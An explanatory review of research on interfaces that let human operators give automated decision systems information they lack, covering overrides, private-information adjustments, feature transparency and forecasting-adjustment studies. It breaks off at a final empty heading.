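# Interfaces that let operators supply information an automated decision system lacks

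## Information that decision systems lack and how people can supply it

An automated decision system is software that predicts, recommends, plans or acts from the data it receives. Shops use such systems to forecast demand, hospitals to estimate risk, and delivery firms to plan routes. A person usually works alongside the software and often knows something relevant that is missing from its data. Researchers in forecasting, robotics, medicine and human-computer interaction have studied how interfaces can let people add this knowledge to the system's calculation, mostly under different names.

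The standard example of information that a decision system lacks predates these systems. It comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (University of Minnesota Press, 1954). A formula with a good record predicts whether a certain person will go to the cinema this week. An observer then learns that the person has just broken a leg. The formula still gives a high probability of a visit because it has no term for broken legs. Its arithmetic and data are correct, but the observer should set the prediction aside.

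Meehl's book compared formulas with the judgement of clinicians, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly every study he could find. He did not mean the broken-leg example as a reason to trust observers in general. A broken leg is unusually good information because anyone can check it and nobody disputes its bearing on a trip to the cinema. Most of what people know on the job is weaker, such as a rumour about demand or an impression that a patient looks worse than her chart indicates. The practical difficulty is letting people add facts like the broken leg to the calculation without letting in every hunch.

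### Private and public information

The operator is the person who works with the decision system and can give it information, whatever their job title. Public information is what the system already uses, and the operator can usually see it too. Private information is what the operator knows that has predictive value but that the system does not use. In Meehl's case, the broken leg is private information, while the person's habits are public.

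An operator's knowledge *z* has predictive value, in the sense used here, if the probability of the outcome *y* given both *z* and the public information *x* differs from the probability of *y* given *x* alone. Knowledge that no one entered into the system can fail this test because *x* may already reflect its effects. For example, a shop manager may know that a rival across the street has closed. If sales have been up for a month as a result, and the forecasting software reads daily sales, most of the effect is already in *x*, and a manager who raises the forecast to account for the closure counts it twice.

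*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) centres on a mathematical model of the overlap between what a decision-maker knows and what an AI system knows. The decision-maker, such as a physician who has learned something during a consultation, has private information, receives a recommendation from the AI and may combine the two imperfectly. Whether the AI helps depends partly on how much its information adds to what the physician already has. The paper's subtitle mentions "correlation neglect", the error of treating two overlapping signals as if they were independent.

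People and machines also tend to hold different kinds of content. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish machine data (sensor readings, logs, database records) from human information, which a person has interpreted before passing it on. In their emergency care example, an algorithm predicts from health data what resources a patient's treatment will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. The software cannot easily assess language abilities, and the staff could not track every available resource themselves.

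### Why the information is missing

Decision systems often lack information because no sensor or data field records it. COVID-19 exposure apps, for example, commonly computed a risk score from how much the Bluetooth signal weakened, how long the contact lasted and an assumption about infectiousness, but they had no variable for masks or venue. Users therefore considered these factors themselves. Schrills and Franke cite interviews in which users of Canada's COVID Alert app supplemented its notices with their own reasoning about the situation.

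Other facts are too new or too rare to have appeared in the training data, the past cases from which a system derives its predictions. The broken leg is also an example of this, because even if a form had a box for fractures, the formula might have too few past cases to estimate how a fracture affects cinema visits. New facts cause the same problem on Wikipedia, where the community's norms change quickly and the AI moderation tools lag behind.

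Decision systems can also lack goals and local rules that nobody encoded. Schrills and Franke imagine an online community whose classifier implicitly rewards terse, punitive replies, while the manager wants to mentor newcomers. More data about the posts would not help, because the software may be ranking replies by the wrong criterion even if its data is all correct.

Engineers can close some of these gaps permanently, for example by adding a language field to the intake form or retraining the model once enough cases have built up. For a burst water main or a one-day festival, such fixes are too slow and hardly worth the cost. Retraining on the same records also will not reveal a goal that was never recorded. In those cases, the system has to get the information from someone who has it at the time.

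### Informing the system and overriding it

Many interfaces give operators no way to supply information the system lacks and offer an override instead. An override replaces the system's output with the operator's own decision but leaves the system's reasoning unchanged. A veto blocks the output without replacing it, and under manual control the operator temporarily does the task directly. All three shift authority from the software to the person. Human-factors researchers discuss such shifts in terms of level of automation, which *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) defines as the amount of control or authority that the AI system has for a given task. Supplying information can give the system a better basis for its decision while leaving its authority unchanged.

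Overriding a system's estimate can lose information, as an invented example based on the emergency-care case shows. Suppose the system predicts that a patient will need 40 minutes of staff time, and a nurse knows that interpreting will add 20. If she can only override the estimate, she enters 60. Ten minutes later, a blood test comes back and the system's own estimate rises to 70. Her figure is now less accurate than the system's, because the override fixed the original 40 minutes along with her 20. If she could have entered the extra 20 minutes separately, the estimate would have risen to 90. The next patient who needs an interpreter will also get too low an estimate, because nothing in the system links her change to language.

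Overriding also leaves the operator to combine her own information with the system's output in her head. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong) found that people tend towards "naive advice weighting": they average their own forecast with the system's using the same weights every time, whether or not they have useful private information.

The consequences can be much worse with physical machines. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) warn of a "tug-of-war" when a person and a machine pursue competing plans. (MAPE-K is a standard control loop in which an autonomous system monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge.) They cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software acted on a false value for the angle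 between the aircraft and the oncoming air and pushed the nose down. The pilots struggled to pull it up, but doing so did not correct the false value.

An override can give a decision system information later if someone records it and uses the record. Wikipedia's editors overrule moderation tools' misclassifications and contribute labels and discussions, which are then used to update the evaluation data and the models' behaviour. This helps with future edits but does little for the one under review, and it requires a community willing to curate the feedback.

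Operators still need the override. A dispatcher who reports a closed bridge and sees the new route cross it anyway must be able to stop the van. People interact with the drone system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe mostly through graphical screens, but they still have hand-held radio controllers for emergencies and for tasks the drones cannot yet perform alone.

### Five forms of input

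Information can enter a decision system in five forms:

- An adjustment: a retail planner raises next week's forecast by 200 units because a festival is coming to town.
- An observation: a rescuer reports to a search drone that a jacket is floating near the north bank.
- A corrected intermediate finding: a radiologist changes "fluid present" to "fluid absent" in the list of findings from which a model derives its diagnosis.
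- A constraint or goal: a dispatcher forbids a route planner to send lorries past a school before nine o'clock.
- An answer to a question: a software agent finds two customers with the same name and waits for the user to pick one.

Of these forms of information, an adjustment is the most like an override, but the operator estimates only the change to the system's forecast, not the final figure. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking for a private information adjustment, which is how far the forecast should move because of private information alone. If that information justifies raising the forecast by 200, the planner enters 200 and the algorithm works out the total. An observation goes in earlier, as input data, and a corrected finding goes in partway through the calculation. Constraints and goals change the standard the system uses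 to choose among options, even when the facts stay the same. An answer may contain any of these things, but the system starts the exchange by asking for it. Some applications mix the forms. In remote assistance, for example, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

The forms divide the work differently between the operator and the software. Nearly any forecasting system can accept an adjustment, because there is always a number to change, but the operator must estimate the size of the effect. With an observation, the operator only has to report the broken leg, but the software needs a model of how a broken leg affects cinema visits. The system may have lacked the information because it had no such model.

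### The steps every form shares

The exchange follows the same steps whatever its form. The operator notices a gap and expresses the missing information, the system interprets and weighs it, and the operator sees the effect. Schrills and Franke describe a similar cycle as a control loop, like a technician keeping an oven at temperature. A person compares the information available for the task with the level they consider sufficient, adds what is missing if they can, and checks again. They present the model as a conceptual framework and say that validating it will need a separate research programme, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for estimating how often they occur.

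To notice what information a system lacks, people need to know what it already has. Schrills and Franke suggest a compact "What I have" summary that lists the values the software has recognised, lets the user edit or remove each one, and has a button for adding a missing field. In an earlier study of automated insulin delivery, they used a similar display to show the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body, so that users could judge whether those inputs were enough.

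Expressing the information takes time, which an operator may not have. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that a static picture of a moving system is out of date within seconds, so an operator who studies the screen, thinks and then types may be correcting a situation that has passed. The entry also has to fit a category the software can process. For example, the software may have no category for "the patient seems frightened," even if that observation is true and important.

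Next, the software has to convert the entry into a form it can compute with and give it a weight. If it treats every entry as certain, an operator's mistake directly affects the decision. Too low a weight leaves the entry with too little effect to be useful. The overlap in Amin and colleagues' model also affects the weight, because an entry that partly repeats the public data should count for less than one that is entirely new.

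Operators can check how the system weighted their information only by seeing its effect. Klein, Woods and colleagues note in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners in joint work may develop ways to acknowledge a signal and send back their reading of what it meant. Similarly, when a dispatcher reports a closed bridge, a route planner can mark the closure on the map and draw the new route beside the old one. If the dispatcher meant the bridge two streets over, they can then see the mistake before a van sets off.

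### From supervising automation to teaming with it

Much of the research on exchanges between operators and automated systems is called human-machine teaming. An older idea is supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, monitors the automation for abnormal operation and intervenes when something goes wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* quotes a 1976 description of it. The team metaphor was in use by 1991, when NASA published *Making intelligent systems team players*, a study of interfaces to its fault-management software. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that people should be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently. By 2018 the term "human-machine teaming" had reached engineering handbooks, with the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering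 Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) at the research organisation MITRE.

Teaming gives people a reason to supply information even when nothing has failed. A supervisor who watches Meehl's formula only for abnormal operation will find none, and so has no reason to intervene. In the version of teaming that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe, people add their own observations to the planning and can reconfigure the mission's goals, and the machine requests support when its confidence is low.

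The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" may mislead users about what the software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". The National Academies' committee acknowledged that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates. It kept the metaphor because it draws attention to interdependence, and said that it does not imply equal authority.

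One experiment suggests that calling a machine a teammate rather than a tool partly changes how people communicate with it. The review *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) describes a study by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a human or an autonomous system and were told either to collaborate with it as a teammate or to direct it as a tool. Participants in the teammate condition sent significantly more chat messages about the task, and as many to the machine as to the human. But messages categorized as performance, information or acknowledgement went only to human partners.

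## What the operator must know about the system first

Operators can add what a decision system lacks only if they know what it already uses. Suppose a bakery's forecasting software uses the school calendar but has no data on roadworks. The manager knows that next week is a school holiday and that the council will close the road outside. If nobody has told her which inputs the software uses, she has to guess. She may cut the forecast because of the holiday, which the software has already taken into account, and leave out the road closure because she assumes the software has that too.

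Call screeners at child-welfare hotlines face the same guess with far more at stake, because they decide whether a report of possible maltreatment should lead to an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners hear the caller's account and can also open administrative records with hundreds of data elements, on matters such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. A risk tool computes a single score from those records, without using the caller's account. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool, whose developers could not use the text of referrals because it never reached the state's servers. Social workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm did use.

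What the caller said is therefore private information, and the records are public. A worker who sees an earlier referral in the records and goes above the score because of it may be counting that referral twice. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) recounts interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners were unsure which information the model had and wanted the interface to show how it related to their own. The paper also cites evidence that call workers avoided some of the errors of omission they would have made by relying on the tool alone. So people can add something useful without knowing exactly which inputs the model has, but they do it partly by luck.

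Specialists also have trouble with the overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model.

### Averaging with a constant weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong built a model of what people do when they have private information and a forecast from an algorithm. An outcome *y*, such as the demand for a product, depends on a public input *x* and a private input *z*. The algorithm receives only *x* and produces a forecast *a*. The person forms a forecast of her own, *h*, and then combines the two:

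final forecast = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

Here *w* is the weight she gives the algorithm, between 0 and 1. Under naive advice weighting, *w* is constant.

When two forecasters work from the same facts, the average of their forecasts is often better than either one because their random errors partly cancel. This reasoning does not apply when one forecaster has a fact that the other lacks.

In the experiments, demand followed this equation:

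demand = 131 + 1.6 × public input + 0.75 × private input

If the public input is 50, the algorithm forecasts 131 + 80 = 211. The table shows two products with this public input but different private inputs. In both cases, the person gives equal weight to her own first guess and the algorithm's forecast. The first guesses are illustrative.

| | Private input of 100 | Private input of 10 |
|---|---|---|
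| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Right forecast | 286 | 218.5 |
| Person's first guess | 270 | 250 |
| Equal average | 240.5 | 230.5 |
| Error of the algorithm alone | 75 | 7.5 |
| Error of the average | 45.5 | 12 |
| Weight on the algorithm that would give the right forecast | −0.27 | 0.81 |

When the private input is 100, averaging improves on the algorithm's forecast but wastes most of what the person knew, since her own guess was only 16 units off. When the private input is 10, she has almost nothing to add, and averaging makes the forecast worse than the algorithm's. A constant weight cannot suit both products because the right weight depends on how much the private information matters.

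The negative weight in the table reflects another problem with averaging. For the product with the high private input, the right answer, 286, is above both forecasts, so no average with a weight between 0 and 1 can reach it. The person's forecast was too low even though she had taken the private input into account, and averaging it with a forecast that left that input out lowered it further.

The formula is equivalent to *a* + (1 − *w*) × (*h* − *a*), so the person starts from the algorithm's forecast and moves a fixed share of the way towards her own. The gap between the two forecasts has two parts, the real effect of the private information and her own error. For the product with the high private input, the gap of 59 consists of a real effect of 75 and an error of −16. For the other product, the gap of 39 consists of a real effect of only 7.5 and an error of 31.5. Equal averaging keeps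 half of each part. She would do better to keep all of the real effect and discard the error, but she can only do that if she knows which part of her reasoning repeats what the algorithm has already taken into account.

### The demand-forecasting experiments

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the model online. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Private information mattered little for every product in the always-low condition and a good deal for every product in the always-high condition. The mixed condition included both kinds of product.

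The mixed condition is the hard one for a person who uses a constant weight, because any fixed weight is wrong for some of the products. In the other two conditions, she can treat every product the same way, trusting the algorithm if the condition is always-low and herself if it is always-high. Prediction error was 20% to 61% higher in the mixed condition. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from it when it was not.

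That pattern is hard to describe as either general distrust of algorithms or general over-trust, because the same habit produces both. Advice to rely on the software more, or less, would therefore improve the forecasts for some products and worsen them for others.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses. Participants were not told how it used them. Error fell by 25%. A person who knows that the algorithm already uses the public input can leave that part of the forecast alone and adjust only for the private input. She can also recognise the products for which the private input should change the forecast very little.

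Telling participants about the algorithm's training data did not help significantly, probably because this information does not identify the missing input. Knowing how many past cases an algorithm learned from, or how good they were, may help a person decide how far to trust it overall, which amounts to choosing a better constant *w*. But this information is the same for every product, so it gives her no reason to treat one forecast differently from the next. She could perhaps work out the inputs from a detailed description of the data, but a plain list of them would save her that step.

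A third experiment tested an intervention designed to stop people from weighting advice at all and to have them depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%. The private information adjustment uses a similar idea and builds this limit into the question the operator answers.

In the experiment, the private input was a number with a fixed effect on demand, whereas a shop manager's private information is more often a half-remembered conversation with a supplier. Feature transparency might help her less, because she would still have to work out how much weight to give the conversation. Still, the experiment probably captures a common workplace mistake. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of the *Management Science* issue that carried the study, cites work by Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010)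 on why users depart from a system's recommendations. One reason is that users think the algorithm leaves out relevant costs or information. A list of its inputs would let them check whether they are right.

### A test with house prices

Holstein and colleagues tested much the same remedy and got a less encouraging result. They use the term "unobservables" for features that influence an outcome but are unavailable to the model, though a person may be able to see some of them. They recruited 664 people in the United States, through the platform Prolific and social media groups for home buyers and property investors, and asked them to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed town. Each person priced 12 houses in a training phase, seeing the true price after every guess, and then 12 more without feedback.

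Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's predicted price. The researchers had removed three of the eight from the model: the rating of the material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This cut the model's accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts should raise the price in half the cases and lower it in the other half. Otherwise, participants could have done well by always guessing higher than the model.

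One group received no prompt about the missing features. Another got a notice at the start of training that named the three features the model did not have. A third group got that notice plus a reminder beside every house, with the three features highlighted in yellow.

The constant reminders changed how people reasoned. Holstein and colleagues used a regression to explain each participant's prediction from the model's price and the three missing features, and its mean squared error was almost half as large in the group with reminders. The change came from people who had browsed for homes a lot. Without reminders, many of them seem to have ignored the model and priced the house themselves. One wrote that its predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information". With reminders, experienced participants were more likely to start from the model's price and adjust it for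 the bathrooms and the finish, as the demand-forecasting experiments suggest they should.

Yet neither kind of prompt made participants' predictions significantly more accurate than having no prompts. On average, participants came about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model did. The advantage was about $17,500 with no prompts, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with constant reminders.

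The simplest explanation is that participants in every group worked out which missing features were useful. They had only eight facts to consider, and the training phase showed them the true price each time. One person who had seen no prompts described raising the price when the ratings were above 6 and lowering it otherwise. When explaining their method, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features. Holstein and colleagues suggest that people might depend more on being told about missing features when they have dozens of facts and slow feedback. A child-welfare hotline is much closer to those conditions, because the records are long and the outcome of a case may take months to emerge.

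Less experienced participants who received the single notice made larger errors than similar participants who received no prompt. They had learned that the model was missing something, but they seem to have adjusted their predictions without a good idea of how much to change them. Constant reminders about the specific features appeared to prevent this. A vague warning that "the model may not have all the information" could therefore be worse than no warning, at least for beginners.

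The type of heating shows why a list of missing inputs can mislead. On its own, heating was a strong predictor of price in the full data. But adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.80%, compared with 6.23% for the rating of material and finish, because the model's other features already accounted for most of its effect. During training, less experienced participants who had received prompts tended to use heating, presumably because the notice identified it as missing from the model. They stopped after the feedback showed it did not help.

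### Seeing the inputs or reading an explanation

A series of experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology started from a related idea, the shared mental model, which in human teams is a common understanding of the task and of what each member can do. The researchers asked whether people would understand an AI system better if they could see the situation it was working from, even without an explanation of its internal workings.

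In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people act as the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. An "AI Mission Computer", whose responses the researchers had fixed in advance, proposed a path for landing a probe. Participants looked at six charts of the path, such as heating rate and landing confidence, and decided whether to go ahead or abort. They then saw the computer's decision and made a final choice. One group saw only this information. A second group could also view the conditions behind the proposal, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. A third group saw those conditions and had to answer questions about them. The researchers split each group again by whether people had to rate each chart, which made six groups.

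Before the computer's decision was on the screen, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not. Final agreement was about 90% whatever people had seen, because those who had not seen the conditions changed their minds more often once they knew the computer's choice. The computer was always right, so switching to its answer improved people's scores, and the experiment could not show whether they would have caught a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless treat the more frequent switching as over-reliance.

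*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) analyses data from 180 people in a later experiment. They did the same task, but the computer's advice was correct 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Some participants saw the conditions, some read a one-sentence explanation of the computer's decision, some got both and some got neither. People with neither made the right final decision in roughly 70% of trials, compared with roughly 80% for people with any of the aids. The difference between the aids was not significant.

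The aids did differ in their effect on reliance. Participants who had only the explanation deferred to the computer somewhat more often, and those who had seen the conditions were better at identifying its errors. The design partly explains this. The computer's failures depended on the weather, which the conditions screens showed. The explanations always supported the computer's decision, even when it was wrong, in which case they cited two or three contradictory or ambiguous charts. Because they were fluent and favoured the decision, they were unlikely to make participants more suspicious of a bad one.

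The comparison has weaknesses. The data for two of the four groups, those with neither aid and those with only the conditions, came from earlier experiments. People who saw the conditions also learned whether the computer judged them safe or risky, and that judgement was always correct, so they had more than the raw inputs. Participants in these experiments had no private information and were checking the machine's advice against facts it already had. That is useful practice for overriding the machine, but only a first step towards telling it something new.

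### Inputs, logic and failure conditions

For an operator, "understanding the system" can mean knowing its inputs, such as which records go into a risk score. It can also mean knowing its logic, which is how it combines those inputs, or its failure conditions, which are the circumstances in which its output tends to be wrong.

Knowing the system's inputs is the most plausible requirement for supplying information it lacks, because it lets operators tell new facts from ones the system already has. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this knowledge reduced error even though the algorithm stayed a black box. However, the house-price result shows that people do not need to be told the inputs if they can find them out for themselves.

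There is much less evidence that operators need to know the system's logic. A result from Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, helps to show why. They prove that explaining a model's prediction does not change the expected performance of an ideal decision-maker, who has the prediction and all the facts about a case and knows how these relate to the outcome. The explanation is a function of the same facts and prediction, so it adds no information about the outcome. Real people do not extract all the information in the facts, so they may still benefit from an explanation that helps them use what they already have.

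In a medical example based on hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated that an ideal decision-maker who knew the facts about a patient would score about 25% higher than one who knew only how common the disease was. They then tested four kinds of explanation, including lists of the most influential features and examples of similar patients. Each kind, on its own, carried substantially less useful information than the facts did. They cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

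The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment with a similar result, in which Wang and colleagues had human evaluators work with an algorithm on loan applications. They varied how rich the information was and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four versions, the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, so the benefit did not depend on seeing the rationale. The evaluators added more value when they used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that a recommendation was flawed.

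Seeing a system's logic can also change operators' behaviour in ways that have little to do with private information. MIT Sloan reports a study of a large fashion company by Kellogg, DeStefano, Menietti and Vendraminelli, in which decision-makers accepted advice more often from a model they could not interpret than from one they could. The researchers suggest that people who can see how a model works may come to believe they understand it. Lower acceptance is not necessarily bad, since some of the rejected advice may have been wrong. But a person who feels she understands a model has a reason to overrule it even when she has no information that it lacks.

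Knowing the failure conditions helps an operator with a different decision, whether to rely on the output at all. If she knows that a landing computer is unreliable in dust storms, she can ignore it during one, but this knowledge does not give her anything to enter into it. The Georgia Tech results suggest that people can learn some failure conditions by seeing the inputs, if the failures follow a visible pattern. Showing the inputs would presumably help much less if the system fails for reasons unrelated to anything on the screen.

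As the heating example shows, an operator also needs some sense of how much a missing fact matters once the system has used everything else. This knowledge falls outside all three kinds, and a list of inputs does not contain it. In the house-price experiment, people got it from prior experience or from feedback. An interface that offers neither leaves operators to guess how large a correction to make.

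### How much to show

Even if a list of inputs helps, showing people everything adds to their workload, which several of the same experiments measured. In the Mars task, Srivastava and Feigh found that participants with any of the aids reported significantly more mental demand than those with none. The aids also made each trial longer, although most of the extra time came from rating the six charts one by one. That task had no time pressure, but for a dispatcher or an emergency nurse, the added minutes could matter more than the added accuracy.

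More information can also make people worse at spotting errors. Holstein and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely on AI output with large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. The researchers limited their own display to eight features because they worried that participants could not scan a longer list. The risk tool in Allegheny County exists for a similar reason. The records hold hundreds of data elements, and workers struggled to use them systematically in each case. Displaying all of those elements for transparency would recreate that problem.

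Not every result supports the worry. In another of the Georgia Tech experiments summarised by Srivastava and Feigh, the researchers varied how abstract or detailed the information about conditions was. Task performance, awareness of the situation and trust in the system held up at every level, even when the detail was overwhelming. But participants in that series had instructional videos and practice rounds, and the task was the same each time.

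A designer can reduce the load by showing categories of input, since an operator rarely needs each value. For the child-welfare score, "uses county records, does not use anything said in this call" would cover most of what a screener has to know. The bakery's software could mark the school calendar as included and roadworks as missing. Guo and Spiess (2026) propose software that highlights a set of features chosen for each case. They argue that this is computationally feasible and helps people combine the algorithm's information with their own. It would suit a hiring manager who has a few minutes for each résumé and wants details she can verify. But a display that changes from case to case is harder to learn than a fixed one, and an operator might assume that the system does not use a feature that isn't highlighted. The operator would therefore still need easy access to a short, fixed list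 of what the system uses and leaves out.

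## Asking for an adjustment and testing whether it helps

A list of the system's inputs shows an operator what is missing, but she still has to say how much the missing fact matters. The interface can display the question "What is your forecast?" or "How far should the system's forecast move because of what only you know?" Suppose the bakery's software predicts sales of 400 loaves and the manager expects the roadworks to reduce sales by 60. She can enter 340 as a direct forecast or −60 as a private information adjustment. The two methods would be equivalent if people made no random errors, since adding or subtracting 400 converts one answer into the other.

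### Why the two answers contain different errors

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong assume that the operator's answer is an input and that the algorithm makes the final prediction. They prove that random human error makes the adjustment the better input. The argument can be simplified as follows. Let *A* be what the public information implies about the outcome, which the algorithm knows, and let *B* be the effect of the private information, which it does not know. The right prediction is *A* + *B*. The operator makes a random error *u* when she works with the public information and another, *v*, when she works with the private information. Her possible answers are:

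direct forecast = *A* + *B* + *u* + *v*

private information adjustment = *B* + *v*

To use a direct forecast, the algorithm subtracts *A*, multiplies the remainder by a weight that it has learned from past cases, and adds the result to *A*. With an adjustment it can skip the subtraction:

prediction from a direct forecast = *A* + weight × (direct forecast − *A*)

prediction from an adjustment = *A* + weight × adjustment

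Suppose *u* has a typical size (a standard deviation) of 15 units and *v* of 5. If the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the direct forecast is typically off by √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8 units, while the adjustment is typically off by 5. The whole difference comes from asking the operator to repeat a calculation that the software has already done more reliably.

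A sensible algorithm gives a noisy answer less weight. If private information typically moves the outcome by 20 units, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 15.8²), or 0.62, for the direct forecast and 20² / (20² + 5²), or 0.94, for the adjustment. The table shows the typical error that remains in the final prediction, excluding the randomness of the outcome. With no human input, that error would be 20 units.

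| Operator's error on public information | Operator's error on private information | Final error using a direct forecast | Final error using an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Even the noisy direct forecast in the top row cuts the error from 20 to 12.4, but the adjustment cuts it more. The adjustment's advantage grows with the error on public information because only the direct forecast contains that error. The advantage shrinks as the error on private information grows, because both answers contain that error and the algorithm has to discount them both once it is large.

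The advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, even one who is consistently wrong. In the demand equation from the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a forecaster might always use 1.2 in place of 1.6 for the public input and 0.5 in place of 0.75 for the private input. For a public input of 50 and a private input of 100, she forecasts 241 when the right figure is 286. An algorithm trained on enough of her forecasts and the outcomes can learn her habit, work back from 241 to the private input of 100, and predict 286. It cannot do this with random error. If she forecasts 256 one day, the algorithm cannot determine whether the extra 15 units reflect something she knows or an arithmetic mistake.

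Ibrahim, Kim and Tong tested these predictions in controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results supported the predicted advantage of the adjustment and the predicted effects of both kinds of error on its size.

The proof assumes that the operator can separate the effect of her private information from everything else, so the question works best alongside feature transparency. The unit also matters, because a festival may raise sales by a tenth whatever the baseline, and a percentage is then easier to estimate than a number of loaves.

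How the software uses the operator's answer also affects how much it helps. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared methods including letting planners adjust the forecast, correcting their judgement statistically, averaging it with the model's forecast, and giving it to the model as an input. "Human-guided learning", in which the algorithm learns step by step how to weight human judgement against the model's predictions, was more accurate than all four.

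### What happens when planners change forecasts at work

Companies rarely ask the question this carefully. In the workplaces researchers have studied, the software typically shows a forecast, a planner can change it for any reason, and the change takes effect in full. These changes are overrides, but the difference between the old and new figures shows what the planner thought she was adding.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared over 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

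*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives more detail on how this happened. The companies were makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, which forecast monthly, and a retailer, which forecast weekly. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and staff from departments such as marketing, production and sales then met to discuss promotions, the weather, stock and recent errors before agreeing a final figure. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The food company changed the most, and it seems unlikely that it had private information about nearly every product every month.

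The next table gives the size of the errors, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that staff changed.

| | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward changes | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward changes | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward changes | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
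| Retailer, downward changes | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward changes improved accuracy by every measure. The manufacturers' upward changes lowered the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that the typical change helped somewhat and a minority were far too large. The retailer's upward changes doubled the error. Percentage errors somewhat exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward changes, because a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low.

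The same weakness appears in how often the changes went in the right direction, which does not depend on that measure. When the manufacturers made an above-median upward change, sales exceeded the system's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller upward changes. For the retailer's smaller upward changes, the figure was 36%, which is worse than chance. The retailer's downward changes went in the right direction about 80% of the time, whatever their size.

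Fildes and colleagues checked whether wrong adjustments at the manufacturers could be explained by bad timing, such as a promotion taking effect a month late, by looking at the adjustment made in the next period. A third of these later adjustments were also wrong, and for upward changes the share was 43%.

The retailer's software, however, forecast poorly. Repeating the latest sales figure would have been more accurate than either its forecasts or the adjusted ones. Some of the planners may therefore have been trying to correct a poor forecast using sales data that anyone could see, rather than private information. A better forecasting method would fix that problem without any input from the planners.

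The pattern has persisted with more advanced software. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, analysed 30 million AI forecasts for individual products, shops and days at a large European retailer in 2019. Planners often made large upward changes, many of them inaccurate, while their large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

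The broadest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which applied a common analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did best. The study also found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand.

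### Which changes are worth making

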